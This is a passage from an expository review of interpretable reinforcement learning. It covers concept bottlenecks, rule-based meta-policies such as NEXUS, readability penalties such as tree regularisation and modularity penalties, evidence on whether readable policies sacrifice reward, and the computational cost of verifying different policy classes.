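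On pictures of birds, the concept models changed their answers more often than the ordinary models at every level of both kinds of change. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference for switching five concepts remained statistically significant. On a dataset with ten broad categories, both kinds of model almost never changed their answers. The number of concepts that flipped predicted changed answers poorly, and how far the model's internal concept values moved predicted them better, since a model may ignore some concepts and depend heavily on others.

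The study concludes that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity instead of removing it. A wrong concept can matter more for a policy than for a classifier, because one bad action can lead to states the agent has never encountered. Raman and colleagues also prove that even if each concept is wrong in only a small share of states, badly placed errors can make the agent confuse the two states it most needs to tell apart.

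### Readable goals and neural skills

Even with well-chosen concepts, rules that select every movement of a joystick can become long. An alternative is to make only the high-level choices readable. On the pole task, a rule might be "if the cart is more than 1.5 units from the centre, use the skill 'return to centre'; otherwise use the skill 'balance'", with a neural network carrying out each skill. A reader would know what the agent was trying to do but not which way it would push next.

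Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. In their system, NEXUS, a language model reads the game's manual and proposes the skills, a reward function for each, and the rules for choosing among them. People then check and adjust the code. All the skills learn at the same time from the same experience, so a skill can improve while another is in control.

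In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. At every step, NEXUS applies these rules in order:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A second version allows several rules to apply at once. If an enemy is close and a diver is available, for instance, a learned Q-function chooses between fighting and rescuing. This is more flexible, but a reader can see only which skills the rules allowed, not why the agent preferred one. BlendRL, another hybrid, mixes a logical policy with a neural one instead of placing rules above neural skills.

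The fixed rules use four conditions and need about three checks per decision. NUDGE, which applies logic rules directly to the basic actions, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions and about 24 checks. But Emunds and colleagues count only the high-level rules, not the neural networks that steer and shoot. So the comparison shows that choosing a goal takes fewer rules than choosing a movement, but not that the whole agent is simpler. They didn't test whether people understand the rules.

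In most cases, NEXUS scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better, and it rescued more divers in Seaquest. The deep agents mostly shot enemies, which is an easy way to score. When the researchers removed all the enemies from the game, both rule-based versions improved on the measures tied to the game's goals, while the deep agents still did poorly. The rules stopped selecting the skill for fighting nearby enemies. Like most SCoBots, the agents received a ready-made list of objects instead of images.

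Emunds and colleagues describe three levels of transparency. The choice of skill is fully readable with fixed rules, the purpose of each skill is readable from its reward function, and the movements within a skill are not readable. An inspector can confirm from the rules that the submarine will try to surface when oxygen is low. But reaching the surface in time depends on the neural skill, which the inspector can only test by running it.

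## Can a penalty during training make a network readable?

The fourth route leaves the network's wiring alone and changes the aim of training. Write θ for all the network's weights and J(θ) for its expected return. Ordinary training searches for the weights with the highest J(θ). Intelligibility-driven regularisation searches for the weights that maximise

J(θ) − λΩ(θ)

Here Ω(θ) measures how hard the network is to read. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how much return the designer will give up to lower Ω by 1.

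Suppose training on the pole task could end in one of three networks. The last three columns give J − λΩ.

| Network | Return | Ω | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 500 | 6 | 494 | 488 | −1,000 |
| Simple | 495 | 2 | 493 | 491 | −5 |
| Always pushes left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The complicated network has the best penalised score at λ = 1, and the simple one does at λ = 2. At λ = 250, the policy with the best score is easy to read but performs too poorly to be useful.

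*Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes several penalties common in reinforcement learning, such as a penalty on large weights, a bonus for varied actions, and a penalty on abrupt changes between updates. They are meant to make learning more stable or improve exploration, and a network trained with all of them can be as hard to read as any other.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

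A penalty, as Glanois and colleagues point out, doesn't restrict the search space, so a poor search can produce a network that is hard to read. A search limited to trees with at most 16 leaves will always produce a tree within that limit, though a poor search will find one that earns less return. Training with a penalty may stop at a complicated network because it got stuck there, or because the extra return outweighed the penalty. The designer can calculate Ω for the finished network and reject it if the value is too high, but the next run may fail in the same way. A low Ω also helps only if Ω measures what makes a network hard for people to read.

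Deep networks usually have many solutions that perform about equally well. If some of these are much simpler than others, a penalty can steer training towards them with little loss of performance. Fitting a tree after training, by contrast, means working with whatever network training produced. Glanois and colleagues therefore expect that considering readability from the start makes it easier to get a result that is simulatable and performs well.

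### Tree regularisation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks that a small decision tree can imitate closely. Their Ω is the average number of tests in such a tree, and their method works as follows:

1. Run the current network on a reference set of inputs and record its yes-or-no answers.
2. Fit a decision tree to these answers and prune it.
3. Count the tests that each input passes through on its way to a leaf. The average is Ω.
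4. Adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions and lower Ω, then repeat.

For a pole-balancing network, the fitted tree might first test whether the angle is greater than 0. If not, it pushes left, and 60% of the reference states end there. The other 40% go on to a test of the angular velocity, which splits them evenly between two leaves. The average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 tests.

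Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the number of nodes because a node count would penalise trees that are short for most inputs but need longer logic for a few outliers. Their measure suits a reader who wants to follow a typical decision, but it is less useful to an inspector, since a branch of 20 tests that only 1% of inputs reach adds just 0.2 to Ω.

Step 4 has the same problem as training a tree directly. The fitted tree changes only in jumps, so Ω has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, which takes all the weights of the first network as input and estimates Ω. The surrogate is a smooth function, so its gradient can be used to adjust the weights to shorten the tree's paths.

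The surrogate learns from examples that pair a network's weights with its true path length. Wu and colleagues typically used only 100 examples on real data, while even the small pole network has 4,610 weights. They added examples from random weights and restarted runs, and dropped old ones as the main network moved away from them. With these measures, the method worked for networks with hundreds of units. In a speech task, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with surrogate retraining and 2,116 seconds under an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Because they retrained the surrogate only every 25 passes, the average was 2,191 seconds, about 4% more than under the ordinary penalty.

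Training with the penalty still produces a network. If that network chooses the actions, the tree from step 2 is only an explanation of it, so the tree's fidelity to the network matters. If the tree chooses the actions instead, the penalty's purpose was to make the network easy to copy.

### The original experiments were not reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues tested tree regularisation only on supervised prediction. Two of their three real datasets were medical and the third was recorded speech. The networks predicted outcomes from a sequence of measurements, and their predictions did not affect the measurements that followed.

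The researchers compared tree regularisation with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (based on their squares). They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On an artificial task with 14 yes-or-no inputs, half of them irrelevant, tree regularisation reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path of 10 tests, while networks trained with L1 or L2 needed more than 25 tests to reach that AUC. On real data, tree regularisation also gave a higher AUC than the other penalties when the networks' trees had similar path lengths, and the table shows the differences.

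| Prediction | Data | Gain in AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sepsis | 11,786 intensive-care patients | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2 to 10 |
| Low immune cell count in HIV | 53,236 patients | 0.03 to 0.15 | 10 to 15 |
| Consonants such as "b" and "g" | 630 speakers | 0.05 to 0.1 | 20 to 30 |

Wu and colleagues consider a tree small enough to simulate by hand if its average path has at most 25 tests. Most people would find this tedious to do often, and some of the speech trees have longer average paths.

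A sepsis specialist reviewed two of the trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation made sense to him because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure, which led to ideas about what the data might be missing. But this tree agreed with its network in only 81% of test cases, compared with 84% to 93% for the other predictions, so the odd rules may come from the tree rather than the network.

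The networks were also more accurate than ordinary decision trees fitted directly to the data. But this comparison combines the network's accuracy with the path length of its tree. Some of the advantage may come from cases where the network and its tree disagree, which the tree doesn't explain. In their later paper, the researchers call perfect agreement undesirable "in some sense", because the network should use its flexibility where a small tree would struggle.

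Applying the method to a policy would raise further problems. The reference states would have to come from the agent's own episodes, which change whenever the policy does. An agent could then lower Ω by staying in states where its choices are simple, even if its rule for other states remained complicated. The average also gives little weight to rare states, such as when a pole is about to fall, where one wrong action can end the episode.

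### A separate tree for each region

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, concede that there is "little guarantee" that a complicated task has a tree that is both small and faithful, and propose a regional version of the penalty. Experts first divide the inputs into regions they already think about separately, such as patients in surgical and cardiac intensive care. A single network still makes all the predictions, but each region has its own tree and surrogate.

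The penalty applies to the region with the longest average path. Suppose the pole task is divided into the left, middle and right of the track, with average paths of 1, 2 and 6 tests. If Ω were the sum, 9, training could lower it by making the network always push the same way on the left, where its rule was already simple. In an artificial example with two regions, penalising the sum did reduce one of them to a single answer. With the maximum, Ω is 6, and simplifying the left further would not lower it.

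The maximum changes abruptly when a different region becomes the most complex, so the researchers use sparsemax, a smoother function that concentrates the penalty on the most complex regions and gives the simplest ones a weight of zero. They report better predictions and simpler decision boundaries on clinical data than with other penalties. But when they trained several surrogates, some settings made the surrogates estimate path lengths poorly, and the regularisation failed. Repeated runs also often reached different solutions until the researchers made training more stable.

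### Penalising long connections

The most direct test in reinforcement learning used a penalty that has nothing to do with trees. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tried to make policy networks split into modules, groups of neurons that each do one job. They gave every neuron a position on a plane, with one row per layer, and made long connections more expensive than short ones. A connection with weight w and length d adds

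log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1)

to the penalty. Lengths run from 1, for neurons directly above one another, to about 1.41, for neurons at opposite ends of neighbouring rows. A weight of 2 therefore costs about 0.10 on the shortest connection and 0.66 on the longest. The logarithm also makes one strong connection cheaper than two of the same length with half the weight each, which encourages the network to use few connections.

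A useful connection might happen to be long, so the training program periodically swaps neurons within a row when doing so lowers the penalty. It introduces the penalty gradually, between 20% and 30% of the way through training, after the agent has begun to learn. Later it deletes the weakest connections and trains the remaining network without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues used three small grid worlds. In Go to Key, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a four-by-four grid. In Dynamic Obstacles, it must reach a goal on a grid of the same size while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third task is a three-dimensional version of Dynamic Obstacles, in which the agent can also move forward and backward. The agent receives the coordinates of the objects, and its return is its success rate. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The table compares networks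 trained without the penalty to networks trained at the penalty strength where modules first appeared.

| Task | Loss of return | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Key | 0.8% | 89% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Dynamic Obstacles, 3D | 12.5% | 96.5% |

Each module handled movement along one axis. One module used the horizontal positions of objects to choose between left and right. In Go to Key, both modules also used the identity of the target key, which the agent needs whichever way it moves. The method made training take 17% longer.

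In the two obstacle tasks, stronger penalties led the networks to rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. When the penalty was strong enough, they used only the goal's position. Such a network is easier to read partly because it no longer accounts for the obstacles, which is part of the task. The penalty therefore changed the policy itself, so the loss of return is to be expected.

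Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm to find the modules automatically. The algorithm groups the nodes of a network so that connections within groups are stronger than chance would predict, but on policy networks it tends to split modules between layers. Their version merges neighbouring groups as long as this improves a score with two parts. The first is isolation, the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside the group. If the connections inside a group total 9 and those leading out total 1, its isolation is 0.9. The second measures how well the groups match another grouping, based on which neurons are active at the same time.

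They then tested what each module does by changing its parameters and running 10,000 episodes. Setting all of a module's parameters to −50 effectively disabled it. In one 3D network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in a Go to Key network it reduced up and down moves by 95%. The modules were less cleanly separated under a weaker penalty. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

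Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module did more harm than disabling it, because the agent moved the wrong way instead of rarely moving along the axis the module controls. In the 3D network, reversal cut return by 73% on average, compared with 36% for disabling. These interventions are better evidence than a diagram of the connections, since they confirm that the module controls what its wiring suggests.

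The method also exposed a fault in the Pong agents, which relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. Because Pong has only one axis of movement, the network formed a single module, and some versions scored a perfect 21 with just 37 parameters. In networks this sparse, the strong connection to the opponent's paddle was easy to see. Delfosse and colleagues had found the same shortcut in their concept-based agents. Retraining without the opponent's position lowered performance only slightly.

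A reader who knows that a module controls up and down moves still doesn't know when the agent will move up. A network with 37 parameters might be small enough for a reader to work that out, but Soligo and colleagues didn't test this with people. The grid worlds also suit the method unusually well because their inputs and actions already divide by axis. On the pole task, all the relevant inputs affect the same push, so a single module is the most likely result.

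### Sparsity, smoothness and clearer heat maps

The L1 penalty drives many weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to follow and may show that some inputs don't matter. Suppose a linear pole-balancing policy has weights of 1 for the angle, 0.5 for the angular velocity, 0.02 for the cart's position and 0.03 for its velocity. Deleting the last two lowers the L1 sum from 1.55 to 1.50 and halves the number of terms. But halving all four weights lowers the sum to 0.775 and doesn't make the policy easier to read, because the score keeps its sign and every push stays the same.

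Sparse networks can still have complicated decision boundaries. On a two-dimensional task with a curved boundary, Wu and colleagues tried many strengths of L1 and L2 penalties and found none that gave both a small tree and good predictions. Strong penalties produced nearly straight boundaries that were simple but inaccurate, while tree regularisation produced a boundary with a few steps that followed the curve better.

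Smoothness penalties make behaviour easier to anticipate by discouraging abrupt changes in the action, either from one moment to the next or between similar states. Someone who knows the force on the cart now can guess roughly what it will be a moment later, but still doesn't know the rule behind it. A readable policy can also act abruptly. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree consisted of readable tests, yet it kept reversing the motor.

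Recent work on such penalties mostly aims at better control. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that strong smoothing requires a large coefficient, which can stop the policy from choosing rewarding actions if applied from the start. It therefore raises the coefficient steadily during training, so the agent can find a good strategy before it has to act smoothly. Soligo and colleagues also found that introducing their penalty gradually gave a better balance between return and modularity.

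A penalty on input gradients makes heat maps clearer. The fastest kind of heat map uses these gradients, which measure how strongly the policy's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, but the maps are often too noisy to be useful. A slower kind blurs one part of the image at a time and records how much the policy's action probabilities change. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) aimed to combine the speed of the first kind with the clarity of the second. They trained a new network to copy the original policy's actions, with a penalty that reduces its response to pixels the slow maps had marked as unimportant.

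They tested this on a grid world, the Atari game Breakout and a driving simulator. In the simulator, a new image arrived every 0.05 seconds. A slow map took 0.97 seconds to compute, so it was about 19 images out of date by the time it was ready, while a fast map took 0.002 seconds. In the grid world, the agent had to fetch a green object. The total importance of empty squares averaged 278 in the original network's fast maps and zero in the new network's. The new networks performed about as well as the originals and were harder to mislead with small, deliberate changes to the image.

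The score for the maps counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty squares as unimportant. It left out the walls and the two distracting objects, so it can't show whether the network ignores the distractions. More fundamentally, a cleaner heat map is still a post-hoc explanation. The heat maps for Delfosse and colleagues' deep agents in Pong looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, but they didn't reveal that the agents depended on the opponent.

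### Penalties on policies that are already readable

Readability penalties have had little testing in reinforcement learning. Only two of the six kinds in the survey by Glanois and colleagues came from reinforcement learning. The 2025 modularity study adds tests on three small grid worlds and Pong. Two other recent studies instead use a penalty to shorten a policy whose form is already readable or nearly so.

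*BASIL* (2025) evolves policies made of if-then rules. It scores each policy by its average return minus λ times the total number of conditions in its rules. Evolution needs no gradient, so BASIL can use this count without a surrogate. Every candidate is a list of rules, so a badly chosen λ can make the list too long or the return too low, but it can't produce a policy in an unreadable form.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) applies an L1 penalty to a soft tree that decides when to maintain or repair parts of a bridge. The penalty removes most of the inputs from the tree's tests. It shrinks the weights during training, while the rest of the policy can still adjust, whereas Silva and colleagues' hardening happens after training. Of the three values of λ tested, the middle one, 0.01, allowed substantial pruning without harming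 performance.

The pruned policy was a simple rule based on how much of a bridge part is in each condition category. If much more of the part is in the second-best category than in the best, repair is probably justified, and if the reverse is true, maintenance may be enough. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the rule's costs were comparable to those of a neural network. Engineers can compare the rule directly with the maintenance rules they already have to follow.

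## How much reward does a readable policy give up?

The losses in the experiments so far range from none to more than half of the reward. A distilled tree with up to 1,024 leaves kept only 46% of its teacher's return on the walking robot Walker2d, while the short maintenance rule for bridges had about the same costs as a neural network. Many researchers still expect a readable policy to earn less reward in every case, because they assume that a simpler model must be less accurate.

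### The case against assuming a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin writes about predictions, such as whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. When the data have meaningful features, complicated models often predict no better than simple ones. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

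Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin adds that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be an unfair test of that trade-off.

Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In reinforcement learning, researchers who read the Pong agents' policies found that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, and fixed the problem. Comparing returns only on the original game would miss this benefit.

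Rudin and five co-authors extend the argument to robots in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They see no reason to believe that an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than a black-box one, given that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. But a robotic surgeon's mistake changes the situation it faces next, while a vision model's mistake has no effect on the next image, so evidence from prediction can't settle how much return a readable policy loses.

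### Linear policies for simulated robots

An early counterexample came from researchers who were looking for simplicity rather than readability. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies to move simulated robots. Each joint's action is a weighted sum of the robot's state variables, much like the score in the linear pole policy. Their algorithm, augmented random search, works as follows:

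1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Choose several random changes to the weights, and test each change and its exact opposite for one episode.
3. Keep the changes that produced the best episodes and discard the rest.
4. Move the weights towards the better version of each remaining pair, by an amount proportional to the difference in return.
5. Repeat from step 2.

On the pole task, one random change might add 0.1 to the angle's weight and subtract 0.05 from the angular velocity's weight. If the policy lasts 300 steps with this change and 200 with the opposite change, the algorithm moves the weights towards the first version. It also rescales the inputs so that they vary by similar amounts, and takes smaller steps when returns vary widely.

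The table compares these linear policies with neural networks trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep learning algorithm. The first two columns of returns show averages over several runs with the same amount of experience. The last column shows the return of the best linear policy across all runs and settings.

| Robot | Linear policy, average | Network, average | Best linear policy |
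|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | about 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 2,072 | about 2,500 | 5,146 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 | 6,722 |

The linear policies did better than the networks on two robots and slightly worse on a third, but on HalfCheetah they earned less than half as much. On a humanoid robot, the best linear policy averaged a return of 11,600, which Mania and colleagues describe as the highest in the literature at the time. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000, because the task gives 5 points per step for not falling. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training because it had led robots to stand still, and restored it for the evaluation.

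Of the 100 training runs per robot, about 70% succeeded, except on Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

A linear policy isn't necessarily easy to read, though. For HalfCheetah it has 102 weights, one for each pairing of the 17 inputs and 6 joints. For the humanoid, with 376 inputs and 17 joints, it has 6,392, more than the 4,610 numbers in the small pole-balancing network. Each weight has a meaning if its input does, but nobody could work through a policy that large in a reasonable time. The humanoid result therefore shows that a policy with a simple form can earn a high return, but it doesn't show that a simulatable policy can.

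### Optimal trees for mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that the approximation error is zero for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal by the shortest route while avoiding rectangular obstacles. They showed that an oblique tree, whose tests compare weighted sums with thresholds, can always represent an optimal policy for these tasks. With k obstacles in d dimensions, the tree's depth grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ.

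The proof extends each obstacle's edges into straight lines across the maze and adds lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangular regions, and the agent can always take a shortest route that leaves each region at a corner. It therefore only needs to know its current region and which corner gives the shortest total distance.

Suppose the goal is at (0, 0). One obstacle covers x from 3 to 6 and y from −1 to 1, and another covers x from 1 to 3 and y from −6 to −3. An agent at (2, −2) is in the region with x from 1 to 3 and y from −3 to −1. That region's corner at (1, −1) is 2 steps from the agent and 2 from the goal, for a total of 4. The totals for the other corners are 6, 6 and 8, so the agent heads for (1, −1).

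The tree finds the region by repeatedly halving the list of lines. In a two-dimensional maze with 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, so finding the region takes about 16 tests, and comparing its four corners takes another three. But there can be more than 40,000 regions, and the tree needs at least one leaf for each, so a reader who can easily follow one decision still can't read the whole policy. In ten dimensions, even one decision may require comparing 1,024 corners.

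The construction also requires a complete map of the maze. Mansour and colleagues don't extend their claim to other domains. They say it is unknown how much reward a readable policy must give up in games such as Go, chess and Atari, where good readable policies may exist that nobody has found. Other researchers have questioned whether even the maze trees are readable, since the proof limits only their depth and nobody measured their interpretability in any other way.

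### Comparing 40,000 distilled policies

That criticism comes from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, in which Hector Kohler and colleagues measured both return and readability. They distilled trained neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller policies from 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network.

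Around 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks, small problems such as balancing a pole or driving out of a valley. Another 5,000 controlled simulated robots. Only about 400 played Atari games, and these took lists of objects as input instead of images. The conclusions about Atari are therefore based on much less data.

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare readability without paying for user studies, so they used two measurements a computer can make. They used the time a policy takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort a person would need to work out that action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to Lipton's two ways of judging simulatability, which can give different results for large trees.

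Both measurements depend on how a policy is coded. A linear policy might be a single call to a library function that hides all its arithmetic. Libraries also use fast array operations that a person can't imitate. The researchers therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python code that does one operation at a time, and timed them all on the same type of processor.

For example, one of their linear policies for Mountain Car calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v:

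Accelerate left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

Don't accelerate: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

Accelerate right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car accelerates right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it accelerates left. At this position, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how the car builds up enough speed to escape the valley.

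Policies of the same class got almost the same readability scores without unfolding, whatever their size. With unfolding, the results broadly agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than linear models and networks.

### What the comparison found

No policy class gave the best combination of return and readability on every task. Small networks tended to earn the highest returns on classic control, and trees on Atari. In Pong, policies needed a minimum level of simplicity to do well, so making them more readable could raise the return. This may be partly because trees run quickly and suit the game's object lists.

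In Seaquest, where the state has 180 features, none of the policies reached the return that the researchers had set as the threshold for solving the game. They compared several properties of the tasks and found that the number of state features best predicted how readable the policies were. This is partly because a linear policy needs a weight for each feature for every action, which comes to 3,240 weights for Seaquest's 180 features and 18 actions.

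The study also compared ways of imitating the teacher. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on classic control and the robots, and DAgger with VIPER's weighting did best on Atari. The researchers couldn't test every combination because their version of the weighting needs a teacher that estimates Q-values for a limited set of actions.

Even with the best imitation method, the average student did poorly outside classic control. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, the averages were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on classic control, at most about 0.33 on the robot tasks and about 0.2 on Atari. These averages include the smallest students, such as networks with two units per layer, so they underestimate what the best readable policies can do.

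All 40,000 policies came from the indirect route, so their losses can show how well networks convert into readable policies, but not how well readable policies could perform if trained directly for return.

### What running time and size leave out

Calculations that a computer does quickly can take a person a lot of effort. Sines and square roots, for example, made formulas much harder for people in Virgolin and colleagues' quiz. Python also multiplies by 30.830 as quickly as by 2, though multiplying by 30.830 is harder for a person.

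Neither measurement depends on what the inputs mean. Pravetz's table for playing Go has 64 rows and would score very well on running time, but nobody knows what the 64 situations have in common. Renaming "angle" to "z" in the pole policy would make the policy slightly shorter without changing its running time, so it would score as more readable. The measurements are therefore stand-ins for simulatability but not for decomposability.

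Unfolding also biases the method against policies with loops. A programmer can read a two-line loop that adds up the distances to 50 enemies, but unfolding turns it into 50 similar steps. This matters little for trees and linear policies, which have no loops, but it would make the method unfair to many of the programs that language models write.

Agreement with earlier user studies is also weak evidence that running time and size measure how easy a policy is to understand. The researchers checked that their measurements reproduced general findings, such as that trees are easier to understand than networks, but they didn't test whether people could predict the actions of the policies they measured. People could find one policy far more confusing than another with the same running time and size.

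### The cost of checking a policy

Readable policies can also be easier for a computer to verify. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. For example, a pole policy might take "leans right", "swings right" and "left of centre" as inputs, and output whether to push right. If it pushes right whenever the first two inputs are true, whatever the third is, those two are a sufficient reason for the push.

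In the table, "fast" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time that grows at most polynomially with the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
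| Are these inputs a sufficient reason for the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier to check than trees or linear models, which supports the usual belief that they are harder to interpret. Trees are easier on one question and linear models on another, so neither is easier to check overall. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that questions about deeper networks are harder to answer than those about shallow ones.

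These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may still be quick to check. Checking time also depends on the model's size. A tree needs more than a million leaves to compute whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are true, while a small network can do it with a few dozen units. Checking the tree may then take longer than checking the network, even if the tree's algorithm is faster relative to model size.

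Kohler and colleagues timed the verification of some of their small networks, using random queries about whether certain inputs could lead to a certain output and choosing cases where the answer was no. Networks that scored as more readable were faster to verify. They cite Barceló and colleagues as having shown that verification time grows exponentially with network size, but that paper proves only that the problems belong to classes widely believed to have no fast general solution.

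The experiment didn't include trees. The best-known comparison between trees and networks is still the Pong experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues point out that such comparisons use different software for the two kinds of policy, which may explain part of the difference.

### Was the policy class too weak, or did the search fail?

When a readable policy earns less reward than a network, the loss may be approximation error or optimisation error. Finding one better policy of the same form proves optimisation error. Proving approximation error is harder, because it requires showing that no policy of that form does better.

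On the simulated robots, for example, the distilled policies in Kohler and colleagues' study mostly fell far short of their teachers. But the best linear policies that Mania and colleagues had earlier found by direct search scored above Kohler and colleagues' thresholds for solving the task on all four robots that both studies used. The studies used different versions of the robots, so the comparison isn't exact. It still suggests that linear policies could do well enough on these tasks and that imitation failed to find the good ones.

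Training runs can provide the same kind of evidence. On HalfCheetah, the average linear policy earned 6,476 less than the network. The best linear policy earned 1,698 more than the average one, so at least 26% of the average policy's loss was optimisation error. The remaining 4,778 could be optimisation error or a limit of linear policies. On Walker2d, the average linear policy earned 4,205, but a linear policy can earn 11,389, so training missed most of the possible return.

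When a linear policy beats a network on Walker2d, or a distilled tree beats its teacher on the power grid, the network also has an optimisation error, so the readable policy may still be far from the best possible policy.

Poor results with a standard tree algorithm are weak evidence about trees in general. Xiong and colleagues note that CART's trees can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible ones. Pruning experiments have a similar limitation. Ringer and Tokic matched each pruned tree with its return, which gives a curve of return against size, but each point is only a lower bound on the best return a tree of that size could achieve.

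Some theoretical results bound the total loss instead. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) proves a limit on how much return a distilled policy can lose compared with its teacher. The limit depends on how much worse the student's actions are by the teacher's estimates, and on how much the two policies differ. A student may differ from its teacher because it can't express the teacher's behaviour or because the fitting went wrong, and the limit doesn't separate these two errors.

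The most convincing evidence that a class is too weak comes from exact solvers, which have proved small approximation errors for trees on small problems, and from tasks that need something the class clearly lacks. A policy without memory can't do well if the right action depends on something the agent saw earlier and can no longer see. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs in a purpose-built language, acknowledges that its method may settle on a readable but inferior program if the best strategy for a long task needs loops or temporal operators that the language lacks.

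A higher return from a larger class suggests, but does not prove, that the smaller class was too weak. The bound by Hu and colleagues allows for this explanation, but a deeper program may also do better than a shallow one in an experiment because its class was easier to search.

It is still unclear whether a readable policy can solve Seaquest. No policy from the 15 classes tested did, but nobody has computed the best return that a policy in any of these classes could reach. All the student policies learned by imitation, and there were only about 400 of them across all the Atari games.

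Better search methods have achieved some of the reward that readable policies might have seemed unable to reach. Bosio and colleagues raised returns by tuning the numbers in programs written by a language model, without changing the type of program.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, extended this kind of search to games with several players. Their method builds on an algorithm that repeatedly trains a new policy to do well against the other players' existing policies. Instead of training a neural network, they have a language model write each new policy as code, and they report performance competitive with their baselines. A loss of reward measured with an older search method should therefore not be treated as a permanent consequence of making policies readable.

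### The cost in computing time

A readable model may match a network's performance but take much more computation to find. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, call this the computational price of interpretability. Their "policies" are sets of logic rules that label inputs, so their experiments involve no actions or rewards, but the search problem is similar.

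Each input was a row of eight images of handwritten digits, where a 1 meant "true" and a 2 meant "false". A hidden set of rules determined the correct label. The system had to learn the rules and train a network to recognise the digits at the same time. In each generation, the training method made several copies of the current system, added a rule to most of them, trained all their networks, and chose one of the best for the next generation.

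The evolutionary method's median accuracy approached 99% over 150 experiments. An ordinary network trained directly on the labels had a median of more than 98% after 100 passes through the data. The evolutionary method trained at least a dozen networks per generation, with five passes each, so two generations took more training than the ordinary network, and a run could last up to 500. Thoma and colleagues argue that the extra training is justified where people need to inspect the rules, as in medicine or credit decisions.

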